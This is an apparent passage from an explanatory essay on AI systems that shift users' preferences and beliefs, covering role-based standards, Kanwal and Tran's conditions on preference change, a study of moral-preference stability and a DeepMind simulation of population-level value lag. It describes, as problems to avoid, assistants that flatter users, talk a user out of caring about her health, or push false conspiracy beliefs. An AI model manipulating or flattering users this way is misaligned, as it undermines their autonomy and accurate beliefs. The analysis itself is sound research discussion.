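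However, higher-order preferences change too. If Bob is already influenced when he starts using the feed, the rule lets him veto his own recovery, which is lock-in again. An agent rewarded for satisfying people's higher-order preferences could also gain by changing them. Higher-order preferences are also difficult to learn, because a click shows what someone wanted at that moment, not whether they wanted to want it. Developers would have to ask people, and some will say they want to be fit because it sounds better.

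### Standards for the agent's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the alignment target with standards suited to the AI system's role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises their argument that preferences are proxies for values, norms and reasons, and can't be the target in their own right. On this view, an annotator who prefers one reply to another is judging which better meets the criteria for that kind of reply in that context, so RLHF aligns a model with those criteria and not with what its eventual users prefer.

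The system's role is relevant, and developers usually know it. People expect a personal trainer to push them a little and a good tutor to get them interested in maths. Few would say that a video feed's job includes changing its users' view of the world. The standard also stays the same when Bob changes his mind, so a system judged by it gains nothing from converting him, unless the person applying the standard has been converted too.

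A general-purpose assistant is harder to judge this way because its role changes from one request to the next. Alice's assistant was something like a dietitian when she first gave it instructions and a waiter when she ordered the burger. Therapists disagree about how far to challenge a client, so the standards for a therapy chatbot would need a lot of negotiation.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could also express such norms as society's reward function. But society's standards change too, partly because AI systems influence them, so the designer would face the same question about society as about Bob.

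### Conditions on how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want and treat alignment as a problem of controlling that influence. Their model resembles a DR-MDP, but it separates beliefs from preferences and the agent's actions from the design of the product. The probability of each possible next step is

$$\Pr(x', \theta', b' \mid x, \theta, b, a, m)$$

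Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ now covers only the user's preferences, $b$ is what the user believes about the world, and the primes mark their values at the next step. The agent chooses the action $a$, such as which video to show. Designers and institutions choose the interaction structure $m$, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for feedback. Separating $a$ from $m$ helps trace a change in the user to its source. If Bob watches for longer because videos start automatically, retraining the recommender may not be the right fix.

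The preferences in $\theta$ have four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The agent tries to increase an estimate of the user's true well-being over the whole trajectory, $\widehat{R}^{\star}$, but may use only policies that satisfy certain conditions, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

| Condition | Requirement | How to measure it |
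|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between the layers of the user's preferences | Compare what each layer would choose |
| Reflective endorsement | Limited dissatisfaction when the user looks back at the end | Elicit or infer the user's retrospective judgement |
| Bounded influence | Limited shift in preferences, in total and per step | Compare with the preferences expected under a baseline policy |
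| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual errors that shape preferences | Score beliefs or forecasts against the evidence |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More of the user's options kept open when their preferences are less certain | None worked out; the paper gives this condition only in words |

Inner coherence illustrates how the formal conditions work. The total conflict up to the final step $T$ must not exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

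$$D_0 + \gamma D_1 + \gamma^2 D_2 + \cdots + \gamma^T D_T \leq \varepsilon$$

Each $D$ measures the disagreement between layers at one step, given the state of the world and the user's beliefs at that step. The factor $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence as one possible measure. It compares probability distributions, and for two distributions it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Suppose Alice would pick a burger nine times out of ten if she followed her immediate wants, and a salad nine times out of ten if she followed her commitment to her health. The divergence is then about 0.53 bits.

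An assistant can reduce this to zero either by helping Alice enjoy salad or, as the soothing assistant did, by talking her out of caring about her health. Inner coherence alone doesn't distinguish the two, although a tight limit on the assistant's influence might rule out both.

A familiar weakness of reflective endorsement is that it uses the user's final preferences, $\theta_T$, so influenced Bob would approve of everything that shaped him. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on when the evaluation takes place and mention evaluating over a longer window as an alternative.

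Epistemic integrity does the most to separate Bob from Diana. For every belief $b^{(j)}$ on which the user's preferences depend, the expected error $\mathcal{E}$ must not grow from one step to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_{t+1})\right] \leq \mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_t)$$

Suppose Bob gives a 10% chance to a false claim that the government staged some event, and a video raises this to 80%. The Brier score, a common measure of error, squares the difference between the stated probability and the truth, so his error rises from 0.01 to 0.64 and the condition forbids the video. It allows Diana's nudge, as long as the trainer doesn't exaggerate the benefits of exercise. It also allows influence that corrects false beliefs, which a rule against all influence would prevent. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Costello and colleagues (2024) found that brief conversations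 with an AI system reduced deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, for at least two months.

The condition covers only factual errors, so, like a requirement of honesty, it doesn't help with Derek's case. It may also be too strict as written, because unlike bounded influence, it involves no comparison with a baseline. If Bob's friends are misleading him, a policy can fail the condition even though the agent played no part in his mistake.

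Measuring any of this is difficult because preferences and beliefs are hidden. The system has to infer them from what people do and say, and asking about them can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate but not when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. A survey that checks whether a chatbot has changed someone's preferences may therefore change them a little too. The paper reports no experiment, and it leaves open the division into layers, the measures of disagreement, the tolerances and the baseline. In education, the baseline might be a human tutor rather than no intervention.

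The conditions also don't remove the need to choose an objective. Someone must still decide what counts as well-being in $\widehat{R}^{\star}$ and set the numerical limits that determine how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran describe their conditions as one possible set and accept that protecting someone's existing course can be wrong where it involves addiction or violence. They would also demand more of systems that have more influence, which seems sensible, since an app that suggests a restaurant once a month has little need for a model of its user's identity.

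### How steady moral preferences are to begin with

Before judging whether a change was acceptable, a developer has to establish that the user's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* shows how difficult this can be even when no AI system is trying to influence anyone. The researchers repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and past violent crimes.

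Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time to make them harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which spanned up to two weeks.

When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from their most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings.

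Participants' answers varied more when they found a comparison hard, weighed more features or took longer to respond. The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But the usual model of random errors around fixed scores also predicts more switching when two options have close scores, so the link with difficulty doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

Better evidence of change comes from models that the researchers fitted to each person's answers, with a separate model for each session. They compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. A person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random errors alone would make the models disagree, but there is no reason for that disagreement to grow with the gap, so the way at least some people decided probably did drift.

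The researchers classed 147 participants as stable in both their answers and their fitted models, and 153 as unstable in both. In the unstable group, the weight people gave each feature shifted considerably between sessions. Models trained on one person's choices to predict new ones had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the stable group. The models' errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests.

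None of this shows why a particular person changed. Someone who picks patient A four times and then patient B six times has the same stability score as someone who wavers between them in no particular order, though only the first looks like a change of mind. Even a clean switch could come from reflection or from boredom with the survey. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't provide this information and recommend asking people for their reasons.

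This makes a limit on influence hard to enforce for an individual user. If Alice would answer a tenth of the questions differently next week anyway, a developer can't tell from her answers whether her assistant caused a shift of that size. The comparison is rough because the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices about strangers, and most people have far more practice with everyday choices, such as what to have for dinner.

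### When a whole population changes

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. A person's values, $V$, are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. $M$ is the assistant's record of those values, and $E$ is the set of values that would serve the person best in present conditions. For one person, ignoring friends and random exploration, the model is

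$$\dot V = \alpha (M - V) + w (E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda (V - M)$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The person learns from society at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its record at rate $\lambda$. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person back towards its record of them.

If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the person ends up trailing behind them by

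$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

With the paper's default values, $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a person without this pull is 20 steps behind. With the pull at its default strength, $\alpha = 0.1$, the lag doubles to 40 steps. The assistant causes this extra lag by acting on a slightly outdated picture of its user, without deceiving them or trying to change them.

Recovery from a sudden shock is slower too. In one simulation, people with $\alpha = 0.1$ soon adapted, while those with $\alpha = 0.5$ remained far from the new conditions. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but its stability theorem implies that they would eventually catch up. The single-person equations with the default rates imply that the remaining gap halves about every 32 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ and every 89 at $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with every 14 without an assistant.

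Some effects appear only when many people change together. Institutions and norms respond to what people value, so if assistants hold everyone back a little, society itself moves more slowly. The paper calls this double stagnation and derives the resulting speed:

$$v_{\text{society}} = \frac{v_{\text{outside}}}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

Here $v_{\text{outside}}$ is the pace that technology or ecology would set by itself, and $\kappa$ is how strongly institutions follow public opinion. If $\kappa = w$, society moves at half the outside pace when assistants exert no pull, and at a third when $\alpha = \lambda$. Each user might be content with an assistant that keeps them consistent, so asking users one at a time would miss this slowdown.

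Strong social ties also draw subcultures with different needs towards a common average that may suit none of them. In networks where a few people have many connections, out-of-date assistants do more damage if they belong to those people.

The paper proposes weakening the assistant's influence when a person has fallen behind, and updating its record faster. This works well in the simulation, but a real assistant would need to know $E$, the values that fit present conditions. The model also assumes that moving towards $E$ is good. The researchers acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful from harmful change, and that ties to older preferences might protect people in a society that was abandoning human rights. If Bob's whole town took up conspiracy theories, the model could classify his resistance as a failure to adapt. The model can estimate how fast a population will change under different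 assistants, but someone has to decide which changes are worth having.

### Developers' written rules

AI companies have begun to write down some of these decisions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec as documents that give models objectives, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts, along with traits such as honesty, curiosity and care. As a whole, such a document is closest to a role-based standard, because it describes how a good assistant behaves whatever a particular user comes to want. It usually lacks the broad agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for. In 2024, the Collective Constitutional AI project partly addressed this by drawing a model's principles from public deliberation.

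The individual parts resemble different approaches. Honesty is much like epistemic integrity, since it limits how a model may influence people but doesn't rank their values. Care for users is closer to privileged reward if it means serving their long-term interests, because the model then has to decide which of Alice's wishes reflect her long-term interests.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 also weighs rules against judgement. Rules are predictable and easier to check, but they can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can turn out badly, whereas judgement can adapt to a new case. A rule that a system must always respect the user's present wishes treats Bob and Diana alike. A model that uses judgement can consider that Diana asked for a trainer last week and that Bob's video is false, even if nobody listed those facts in advance. But outsiders can't easily tell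 beforehand which changes the model will find acceptable. Its judgement also comes from training, and training on users' ratings has already produced models that flatter people.

The DeepMind researchers expect judgement to handle changing circumstances better than fixed rules do. But they also find that one developer's values can make a population more uniform. In their model, two groups whose circumstances favour the values +1 and −1 settle at those values if left to themselves. If every assistant also draws its user towards a neutral constitution at 0, at the same rate as people learn from their surroundings, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. They suggest that a constitution could instead contain different principles for different contexts. A fitness app and a news feed could then follow different rules about nudging their users.
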